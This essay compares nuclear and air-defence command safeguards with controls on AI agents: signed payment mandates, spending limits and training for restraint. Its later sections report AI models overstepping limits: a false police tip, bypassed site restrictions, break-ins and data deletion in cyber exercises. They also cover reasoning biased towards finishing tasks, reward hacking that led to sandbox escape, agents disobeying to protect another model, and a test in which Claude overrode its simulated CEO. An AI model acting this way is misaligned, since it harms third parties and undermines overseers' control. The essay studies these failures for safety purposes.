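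This approach could have helped with the Tornado. The British inquiry thought Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A commander who could enter rules for one campaign could have made that change.

Rules of this kind still leave room for human mistakes. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. Their display gave its altitude but not how fast the altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings in their heads during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in combat on ships with earlier systems, had pushed in the 1970s for a display of the rate of change. In the Tornado shootdown, by contrast, the operator accepted a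 mistake made by the software.

The tests were not always realistic either. A government audit published three weeks after the airliner's destruction found that crews in trials could often guess when an attack would come and from roughly which direction. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

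A cruiser also has a large crew and its captain on board, while the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was a small unit waiting for its communications equipment. Any difference in their safety records could therefore have causes other than how each service writes its rules.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a more formal way to set a machine's limits before it goes into action. She bases it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. Commanders would write an advance control directive recording what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for people to follow, or too slowly for them to keep paying attention.

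The commanders would first have to learn how the system behaves, through trials, exercises and simulations. A simulation could slow down a missile engagement so they could examine each decision, or speed up a months-long underwater patrol. They would then agree on limits with expert advice and no time pressure. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the system's actions with the directive and hold the people who had authorised it responsible.

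Devitt presents this as a starting point and does not specify what a directive should allow or forbid. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for a directive to work. The medical comparison has a further weakness, because patients accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander's directive also puts at risk people who never agreed to it, such as the Tornado's crew.

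Suppose a directive had allowed the Patriot battery to fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile only if it had its IFF codes and a data link to headquarters. The battery had neither, so it could not have fired at the Tornado or defended itself against a real missile. A commander might reasonably accept that risk in Iraq but not against an enemy with many such missiles.

Limits on time and area reduce the harm an error can do. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen, whereas the Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in recognising targets, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target.

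Setting limits for AI agents is harder because they can change after testing. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan military data and present commanders with options, and promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and found that such agents weaken all eight assumptions behind those practices. For example, testers usually assume that people will use the same system they tested, but an agent with a memory may behave differently a week later, and it may choose tools or bring in other agents that nobody tested.

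They conclude that current methods can't support a broad claim that such a system is safe. As their methods mature, testers may be able to support narrower claims, such as one about a defined mission, with limits that software enforces while the agent runs and measurements of how much its behaviour varies between runs. Test results should also expire under stated conditions, and somebody should be responsible for the remaining doubts. Under this approach, a directive for an agent would need to be renewed whenever the agent's tools or memory changed, even if the commander's wishes stayed the same.

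The paper does not settle how to test whether people can supervise these agents effectively, but it warns that having an operator present does not prove there is oversight. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado left decisions to commanders, as Agent Network is supposed to do.

### A veto without time or information

An operator approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado. The F/A-18 was shot down after an officer gave an order without realising it would make a launcher fire. The table gives estimates of how several changes would each have affected the two cases.

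| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria based on Iraq's actual anti-radiation missiles | Probably prevents the shot | No effect, because the software reported a ballistic missile |
| Cockpit warning of a failed IFF | Probably prevents the shot, because the aircrew can follow the procedures for a failure | No effect |
| Consent required for each engagement | No effect, because the operator did consent | Prevents the accidental order, but the officer might still have approved the shot |
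| More time to decide | Probably prevents the shot | Helps only if somebody recognises the false track |
| A wider picture of the airspace | Probably helps | May help, if it shows that other radars see no missile |

Extra time would have helped the Tornado's crew mainly because the software would have corrected itself, without the operator having to notice anything. If the false track had persisted, an operator with another minute but no other source of information would just have looked at the same symbol for longer. A fully alert person with a minute and a single display can make the same mistake as a programmer who may have plenty of time but approves an agent's commands out of fatigue.

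If the people who could veto a launch lacked the time and information to do so, most of the decision was made by whoever wrote the criteria, chose the mode and sent the battery to war without its communications equipment. Investigators can miss this if they concentrate on the last person who could have stopped the firing. Ding found that the Department of Defense's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

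## Agents that buy without asking: signed mandates and spending limits

People who let an AI agent shop for them must describe the right purchase before they have seen it. Whoever wrote Patriot's criteria faced a larger version of this problem, because they had to describe a hostile missile before one appeared.

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on a cheaper plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working after the user leaves, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, a Dot does background research alone, with read-only tools. In a demonstration, one suggested two dinner deliveries to a user who was working late, then waited for approval before placing the order.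 Users can write rules that block an action or require approval for it, and they must always change passwords themselves.

A new Dot can access only its own computer and asks for each further tool when a task needs it. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) writes that these requests felt natural and made him comfortable letting his Dot do more. This is a sensible way to start, but the access only grows unless the user removes some. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing an app's permission does not revoke access to the account behind it. To revoke it, the user has to disconnect the account.

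The same help page lists four settings for connected apps, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". It gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that may need extra review. If an app offers "Allow all actions" and the user selects it, ChatGPT can perform any supported action in that app without further prompts, though OpenAI's safety checks may still stop some of them.

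OpenAI is stricter about payments through ChatGPT Wallet, which it released in November. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before every purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID. A Dot using the wallet therefore can't yet buy without asking. It also never sees the real card number, and neither does the seller, because the card network issues a substitute. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. That would be predelegation, as in Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders.

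xAI's agent, Grok Bot, runs most actions after an automated review, without asking the user. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* recommends that users set explicit boundaries for purchases, and notes that an approval does not reverse work the agent has already completed.

### What the user signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way to prove that a user authorised an agent's purchase. More than 60 firms backed the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version focused on purchases made when the user is present. The current version, 0.2, also covers purchases made when the user is absent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is taking over the protocol's standardisation.

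Companies can back a protocol well before it is accepted at checkout. Worldline, a payment processor, still presents AP2 to merchants as something to prepare for, and describes it using terms from the older version.

AP2 works through mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital documents that set out what an agent may buy or pay. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a mandate and whether its text has changed since. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, requires two mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the means of payment) and to others that handle the payment.

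The user approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls. AP2 bars AI models from this screen and from the checks that follow, because it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

If the user is present, she sees the finished basket and signs "closed" mandates for exactly that basket. To let the agent buy in her absence, she signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a basket that meets the conditions, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with her open ones. A thief who copied an open mandate could not use it without the agent's secret key, a protection that the PocketOS token lacked.

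The checks are less independent than the number of roles suggests, because one company may supply the agent, the trusted surface and the payment credential. Sellers and payment companies may also accept mandates signed by an agent provider they trust instead of by the user. A break-in at that provider could then defeat several checks at once.

### Two tickets, tonight

Suppose a user in Chicago tells her agent to "buy two concert tickets under $150 each if they go on sale tonight", and names the band. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user to confirm with a fingerprint or similar check. In plain words, she signs these conditions:

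| Condition | Mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets to a concert by this band | Checkout | Ticket seller |
| Bought from the official ticket seller | Checkout | Ticket seller |
| Total below $300, including fees | Payment | Credential provider |
| Charged to one named card | Payment | Credential provider |
| Signed with this agent's key before midnight | Both | Both |

The price limit is in the Payment Mandate so that the ticket seller need not learn the most she would pay. Under AP2, agents should reveal to each company only the conditions that company needs to check.

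A proper purchase then goes as follows:

1. At eight o'clock tickets for the Chicago concert go on sale at $138 plus an $8 fee. The agent puts two in a basket, and the seller returns a signed description of it with a total of $292.
2. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the seller's description, which would no longer match if anyone altered the basket.
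3. The credential provider checks the signatures, the card, the total and the time. It then issues a payment credential for this purchase.
4. The agent passes the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the seller, which checks that the basket is the one it offered and that it meets her conditions.
5. The seller's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this basket, and takes the money.
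6. The seller and the processor issue signed receipts. Together with the mandates, these show what she authorised and what the agent bought.

Now suppose the fee is $14. Each ticket then costs $152, so the total is $304 and the credential provider refuses. The refusal is right if $150 was a firm limit. But if she meant "about $150" and would happily have paid four dollars more, the refusal is a false block, and the concert may have sold out by morning.

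In the third case, the band is also playing in Milwaukee, 90 miles away. The Chicago tickets don't go on sale until Friday, but the Milwaukee ones go on sale tonight at $146 including fees. The agent buys two Milwaukee tickets, which she doesn't want. The purchase still passes every check, because the band, seller, number, price, card and time all satisfy the mandate.

| Added or changed condition | What it fixes | What it costs |
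|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to $320 in total | The $304 purchase goes through | The agent may spend up to $20 more on a purchase she would have refused |
| Ask her if the price is within 10% above the limit | She can approve the $304 purchase | The tickets may sell out before she answers |
| The venue must be in Chicago | The seller rejects the Milwaukee tickets | It also rejects a concert in Rosemont, a suburb she would gladly travel to |
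| The venue must be within 30 miles of her home | Milwaukee fails and Rosemont passes | The seller needs software to check distance and may learn roughly where she lives |
| Ask her before any purchase | She can catch the wrong city | The agent can't buy while she is asleep or busy |

She can only add conditions that ordinary code can check, because AP2 requires anyone who defines a new type of condition to specify exactly how to evaluate it. AP2's concert example includes a wish to be close to the main stage. Somebody would have to turn that wish into a list of sections or rows, which might include seats behind a pillar.

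Exact checks have one large advantage over a reviewer model, though. An agent might get a dangerous action past Claude Code's reviewer by trying variants, but a price check that rejects $304 will reject it every time. The agent can still look for a loophole in the mandate's wording. If the mandate allowed "up to two" tickets, an agent whose $304 basket had been rejected could buy one ticket for $152 and meet every condition, leaving her with only one seat.

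Other false blocks happen before anyone reads the mandate. Ticket sites and shops have spent years tuning their defences against automated buyers. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, reports that fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases by agents, and that OpenAI is asking sites to recognise signed requests from its agents. Some companies block agents on purpose. Constantin lists Amazon and United Airlines, which said in November that it would stop agents booking tickets. The user can't prevent either kind of block by writing better conditions.

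### Expiry, revocation and running totals

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished its task. The ticket mandate expires at midnight, so a leftover copy can't be used the next day. But if a crash on the seller's website delays the sale until 12:15, the agent will miss it because the mandate has expired.

A user may also change her mind before the mandate expires. The main AP2 specification doesn't describe how to revoke an open mandate, which makes a short expiry more important. Telling the agent to stop might work, but only if the agent complies. It would be safer to tell the credential provider, since the agent needs a credential from it to pay, but this can't undo a purchase the agent has already made.

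A limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. An agent with a $50 limit that makes 20 purchases a month can spend $1,000 without breaking it. It could also sign up for a $15 monthly subscription, which would cost $180 over a year. A $400 monthly cap would stop the repeated purchases after eight at the full $50, but it might then block a prescription refill in the last week of the month.

Under AP2, an agent that has presented an open mandate must not present it again unless it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Without this rule, an agent could send the ticket mandate to two sellers at once, and the user might end up with four tickets and a $584 bill. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the one party AP2 treats as a potential attacker, so someone else should enforce it. The credential provider is in the best position to do so because it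 handles every payment from the user's card. If the user has two cards with different providers, though, neither provider sees the total.

Sub-agents make a total spending limit even harder to enforce. Suppose the shopping agent asks two specialised agents to try different sellers. If it gives each the full $300, they can spend $600 between them, but if it gives each $150, neither has enough to buy the pair of tickets. They could share one budget, with the first to find tickets reserving the money, but both would then depend on a shared record that has to work at the moment of sale. The current AP2 specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

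### Who pays for Milwaukee

AP2's documentation raises but does not settle the question of who is accountable for a mistaken purchase. The protocol supplies evidence on which payment networks are supposed to base their liability rules. The table gives the likely outcome, inferred from what the mandates and receipts would show.

| What went wrong | What the record shows | Who probably bears the loss |
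|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $304 despite the limit | A payment outside the mandate | The company that should have refused it |
| The seller never delivered the tickets | A valid purchase without the goods | The seller, through an ordinary card dispute |
| She asked for Chicago, but the agent left out the city and she signed | A purchase within the mandate | The user, unless the agent's provider compensates her |
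| She never mentioned a city | A purchase within the mandate | The user |

ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but a genuine ticket to Milwaukee isn't defective, even if the agent bought it by mistake. The legal right that *Delegation Rights* proposes would also leave the user as the contracting party.

The third row of the table is the troubling one. If an agent exceeds a signed mandate, the user can use the mandate to show that she never agreed to the purchase. But if the agent drafted the mandate badly, her signature counts against her. The mandate contains the conditions she approved but not the conversation in which she said "Chicago", so she would need a separate record of that conversation.

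There is a good argument for making the agent's provider pay in that case. The provider can easily have its agent ask "Which city?" and can fix the fault for every other customer, whereas the seller could not have known what she wanted. Holding the provider responsible for every regretted purchase would go too far, since a user could read a bad review of the concert and claim that she had always wanted a different one. Keeping a record of the conversation would help to distinguish the agent's mistakes from false claims, but it would reduce her privacy.

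A right to cancel within 24 hours would avoid much of the argument. But ticket touts could then have their agents reserve hundreds of seats and cancel the ones they failed to resell, so sellers would need to limit cancellations, perhaps to a few per customer.

### Why predelegation suits purchases better than bombs

Eisenhower's commanders judged for themselves whether his conditions had been met. The ticket agent doesn't make the final decision on whether a purchase meets the limits on price, card and time, because companies outside its control check them. A mandate is therefore a tighter form of predelegation than Eisenhower's, at least for conditions that code can check.

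Mandates also avoid the conflict between predelegation and a coded lock. A general needed his code in advance, but the ticket agent can wait for its payment credential until it has found a basket, because the credential provider will normally still be running at eight in the evening. The user can therefore approve the purchase in advance, and the lock stays shut until the agent is ready to buy. If the provider's service is down, the agent can't buy, but missing a concert is a tolerable loss.

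The stakes also justify a much looser threshold. If the Milwaukee tickets are worthless to her, she loses $292. Suppose the right concert is worth $200 more to her than the tickets cost, so a false block loses her $200. By the earlier formula, the agent should buy if the chance of a mistake is below 200/492, or about 41%, compared with 0.1% for the server deletion. Asking her a quick question would still be better whenever she is awake to answer.

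Agents also make enough purchases for providers to learn from the mistakes, though a single user learns slowly. If 1% of an agent's purchases are wrong, a user whose agent makes five a month will see a mistake about once every 20 months. At the same error rate, a provider that handles a million purchases a month would have 10,000 mistakes to study each month, if users report them.

The lessons may not carry over to new conditions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. Months later, with better models and oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it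 gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The company could afford these losses, but the agent's success with one group of customers was poor evidence of how it would do with the next.

A cap also limits the loss for only one user. If a fault in a popular agent made it buy Milwaukee tickets for 10,000 Chicago fans, they would spend about $2.9 million in total, and many people in Milwaukee would find the concert sold out. Providers therefore need their own limits, such as pausing purchases when an unusual number of agents start buying the same thing.

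Predelegation works well for small purchases with a firm cap, a short expiry and checks outside the agent. It works less well for a Dot's other powers. For example, a spending limit wouldn't stop a Dot from emailing a customer's medical records to the wrong person, because the email costs nothing to send.

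## Launch officers and Claude: how far control rests on the delegate's own judgment

A spending limit doesn't restrict what a personal agent writes in an email, so the user depends on the agent's judgment. Nuclear forces also depended on judgment, because locks and procedures cover only the situations somebody foresaw. In other situations, governments relied on the people who handled the weapons, and tried to choose them carefully.

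### Screening the people

The US Department of Defense does this through the Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the early 1960s. People who launch, load, maintain or guard nuclear weapons, or who handle the codes, need certification under it. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Investigators check the candidate's background, and medical staff look through health records for anything that could affect judgment.
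2. A certifying official, usually the candidate's commander, interviews the candidate and decides.
3. The checks continue for as long as the person holds the job. Colleagues, supervisors and doctors have to report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, debts, a family crisis or a new prescription.
4. The official can suspend somebody from nuclear duties at once, or remove them for good.

In the mid-1970s the programme covered nearly 120,000 people, and the services removed about 5,000 of them a year, or one in 24. The continuing checks were catching people who had passed the first screening, and many of them had been working around nuclear weapons until somebody noticed a problem.

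The programme also relies on people to report their own problems, even though they may lose their jobs for doing so. And it judges them one at a time, so it can miss a fault they all share. In 2014 the Air Force found that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been passing each other the answers to monthly proficiency tests. The investigation implicated nearly half of the base's launch officers, all of whom had been through the screening. Officers said that anything short of a perfect score could hurt a career.

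Screening can remove people who are unstable or dishonest, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a sound officer will judge a strange situation correctly.

### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and pass it up the chain of command. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

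He later gave several reasons. The satellite system was new, and as an engineer he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, though they could not have detected a missile until several minutes after launch. He also expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and the system had reported only five.

That last argument is stronger than it may sound. Suppose one real attack in 1,000 would open with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. If Petrov had started out giving any warning an even chance of being real, seeing only five missiles should have cut that to about one in 500, but he later recalled being only about half sure.

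Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. More worryingly, he thought the other officers on the rota, career soldiers without his engineering background, would have reported an attack. If so, the Soviet Union's protection against this false alarm depended on who was on duty.

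### Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him out of training, and he asked for other duties. The Air Force told its board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". In 1975 the Air Force discharged him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership".

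Accounts differ on whether Hering would have turned his key. General Russell Dougherty later said Hering had always attached conditions to doing so. Hering said he had always promised to obey, though with a troubled conscience unless somebody explained the checks on the president. If Hering's version is right, the Air Force lost an officer who would have carried out his orders, and taught everyone else in training not to ask about those checks.

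The Air Force had a case, though. Petrov could check a warning against what he knew about satellites and war plans, but a launch officer has only the codes, which match whether or not the president is sane. An officer who refuses when uneasy will therefore refuse proper orders about as often as wrongful ones. Judgment helps with "never" only when the delegate has information to tell the two apart.

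Even when officers can partly tell proper orders from wrongful ones, it is hard to use their judgment without weakening "always". Suppose each officer would refuse 5% of proper orders and 50% of wrongful ones, independently of the others. A crew of two then carries out 90% of proper orders, which is far too few for a nuclear deterrent, and 25% of wrongful ones. The Air Force has five launch centres per squadron. If any two crews are enough to launch, a proper order succeeds 99.96% of the time, but a wrongful order succeeds 37% of the time, because two willing crews can launch even if the other three rightly refuse. If the refusing crews also tried to cancel the launch, they would stop more wrongful orders but also more proper ones.

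The same tension arose in a test of Claude reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). Anthropic's researchers created a scenario in which Claude discovered that a new model, close to release, appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Claude to stop raising the matter, but Claude carried on and helped an employee blow the whistle. Claude's behaviour somewhat resembles Petrov's if the simulated executive was reckless, but if he had known that the test was faulty, Claude would have been overruling its principal on worse information. The researchers designed the scenario to force a choice, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in a real company.

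An agent may also use its own judgment for purposes that have little to do with conscience. In another set of case studies, Anthropic describes agents that disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague.

### What Claude did on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic gave an account of what Claude had done when nobody had told it exactly where to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action:

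- running commands on somebody else's server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting at data that a site had reserved for people with a token or a paid subscription
- getting around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

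The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

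Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost 12 weeks after Claude had sent it, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic classifies most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The agent at PocketOS that went looking for a token did much the same, and auto mode's reviewer is largely meant to catch such overeager actions.

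The false tip looks like a different failure from persistence, in which the agent treats an existing rule as an obstacle. As Bot Mutiny explains, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out forms, so the model had no restriction to work around. A human temp with the same list would have known not to invent a witness to a murder. Adding forms to the list would prevent a repeat, but would not prevent failures involving other actions the list omits.

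Anthropic responded by changing its training and by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The second measure doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. It makes the tests less realistic, but this is a less harmful false block than stopping a customer's work. However, it applies only to evaluations, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that Claude had also worked around site restrictions during internal use.

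### Misreading the evidence

Anthropic considers those cases much less severe than four earlier ones. In September 2026 it published an assessment of cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its released products, as is usual in such tests.

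In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that description in September, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now identifies two problems in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when doing so could cause harm.

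To reach this view, Anthropic's researchers reran the models from particular points in the original records, sometimes after editing the evidence.

| Model | How it read the evidence | What it did | What happened in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept stating that the internet was simulated | Released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
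| Internal research model | Checked whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised its mistake | Usually carried on with the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records | Went ahead much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |

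The best evidence of bias comes from a test in which the researchers showed individual results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, each to a fresh copy of the model without the history. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence well enough when it had no task to finish.

Petrov looked for evidence against his machine's report of an attack, whereas Mythos 5 explained away evidence against the claim in its prompt that it was offline. Unlike the mistakes of the crews at Minot, its mistakes tended to favour finishing the task. Such errors are harder to guard against than carelessness because they get worse when the task is blocked, which is when the agent has most reason to stop.

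Similar behaviour also occurred without a false statement in the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

The fourth incident in the September assessment has been studied less, but it resembles Hering's case in one respect. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Hering asked for other duties, and the Air Force discharged him. A delegate can only be expected to stop if it has that option, so an agent needs a command that ends the run and reports the reason to a person.

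### Can training do what screening did?

Unlike the Air Force, which has to choose launch officers from adults whose characters other people formed, an AI company forms its model's character itself. That ought to be an advantage, but the training can also produce the fault that the company later has to screen for.

Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts huge numbers of tasks and is rewarded for success. Some of those tasks contain mistakes that let the model get the reward by cheating, or leave it no other way to succeed. A model that practises on them learns that getting around obstacles is rewarded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments with such flaws. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment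 and attacked other systems to get a better score. Before that training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree.

Anthropic had been trying to remove such flaws for months. During a freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of its environments for various problems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left the flawed tasks in use. The company suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the break-ins, though its September assessment found no single root cause.

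Good practice might teach a model restraint, since bad practice can make it reckless. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of teaching restraint to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training text is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

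| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving properly in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

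The first kind of training, which showed the model the right action about 10,000 times, barely helped. Adding the reasons helped a great deal. The last row is the most interesting because in that training the model never faces a dilemma itself and only advises people who do. That training also did best on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on near-copies of the test mainly improved the test score.

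The researchers think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning along with correct answers. In one check that supports this, they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Misbehaviour went back up to 19%, so the subject matter alone did very little. But the rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

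Teaching a delegate the reasons for a rule brings back the Air Force's worry, because a delegate that understands the rule's purpose may decide that it doesn't apply in a particular case. Kutasov and colleagues addressed this in their best set of dilemma examples by instructing the model that produced them to object openly to any rule it found unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans. Hering said he held the same position.

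It is much less clear that the lesson carries over to real work. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 came later, so they had presumably learned why blackmail is wrong, but they still broke into real companies. This may be because a blackmail scenario is obviously about ethics, while ten or more hours of technical problem-solving contain no moment that looks like a moral choice. The training may have taught the models how to behave once they notice a dilemma without teaching them to recognize one.

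In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summary is considerably gloomier than the one Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave seven months earlier.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports discouraging results from training a model on documents about AIs that behave badly or well. Documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations like those described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and agent work, the kind of document made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents and stories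 survived later training. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so both findings could be correct, but a method that works for one company and not the other is not a dependable substitute for a lock.

Theory also gives a reason to expect restraint to have a drawback. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses a principal who can train an agent in only some situations. The agent does as it was taught in those situations, and partly adjusts its own preferences, which guide it everywhere else. The best training generally over-corrects. If an agent is too persistent, for example, the principal should teach it to give up sooner than is ideal in training, so that it gives up at about the right point in other situations. This leads to some false blocks on familiar tasks but fewer missed dangers on unfamiliar ones.

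Gao and Wolitzky find that more malleable preferences in an agent help the principal if the principal knows which preferences the agent could end up with and these include full agreement. Otherwise, malleability can do harm. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the case where it can do harm, because neither can list the characters its training might produce.

### One officer and many copies

Suppose an army has 1,000 launch officers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to fire without an order. The army should expect about one such officer. The others can stop him, and once the army has found him it can remove him and keep the rest. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI model that has a one in 1,000 chance of an equally serious flaw. The expected number of flawed copies is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance that none has the flaw and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000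 do, which would leave no sound copy to stop the others.

Human officers are not fully independent either, as the cheating at Malmstrom showed. But they have different histories and doubts, and the Soviet Union benefited from this when the officer on duty happened to be an engineer. By contrast, four of the runs in the September assessment used Opus 4.7 on the same exercise, and in all four the model attacked the same real company.

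In return, a company can examine a model in ways that no army could examine an officer. Nobody can put Petrov back in his bunker to find out how often he would report a false alarm. Anthropic could rerun the situation in which its internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the internet was real. The reruns suggest that the model's restraint was largely luck, although on the original record alone it looks like the conscientious one of the three.

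A company can also collect far more evidence than an officer's commander could. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, for a model as for a warhead's safety parts, and a company can easily run that many on a model. But a model may face the same situation far more often than a nuclear force that has never had to launch. If customers put the model in that situation 100,000 times a month, that rate still allows up to 100 failures a month.

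The bigger difficulty is choosing which situations to test. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

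Even those figures are hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They may be more careful on the real internet, or they may have the same bias as Mythos 5 and happened to be right this time. The Air Force has a similar problem, because turning the key in a simulator shows only what an officer does when he knows that no missile will launch.

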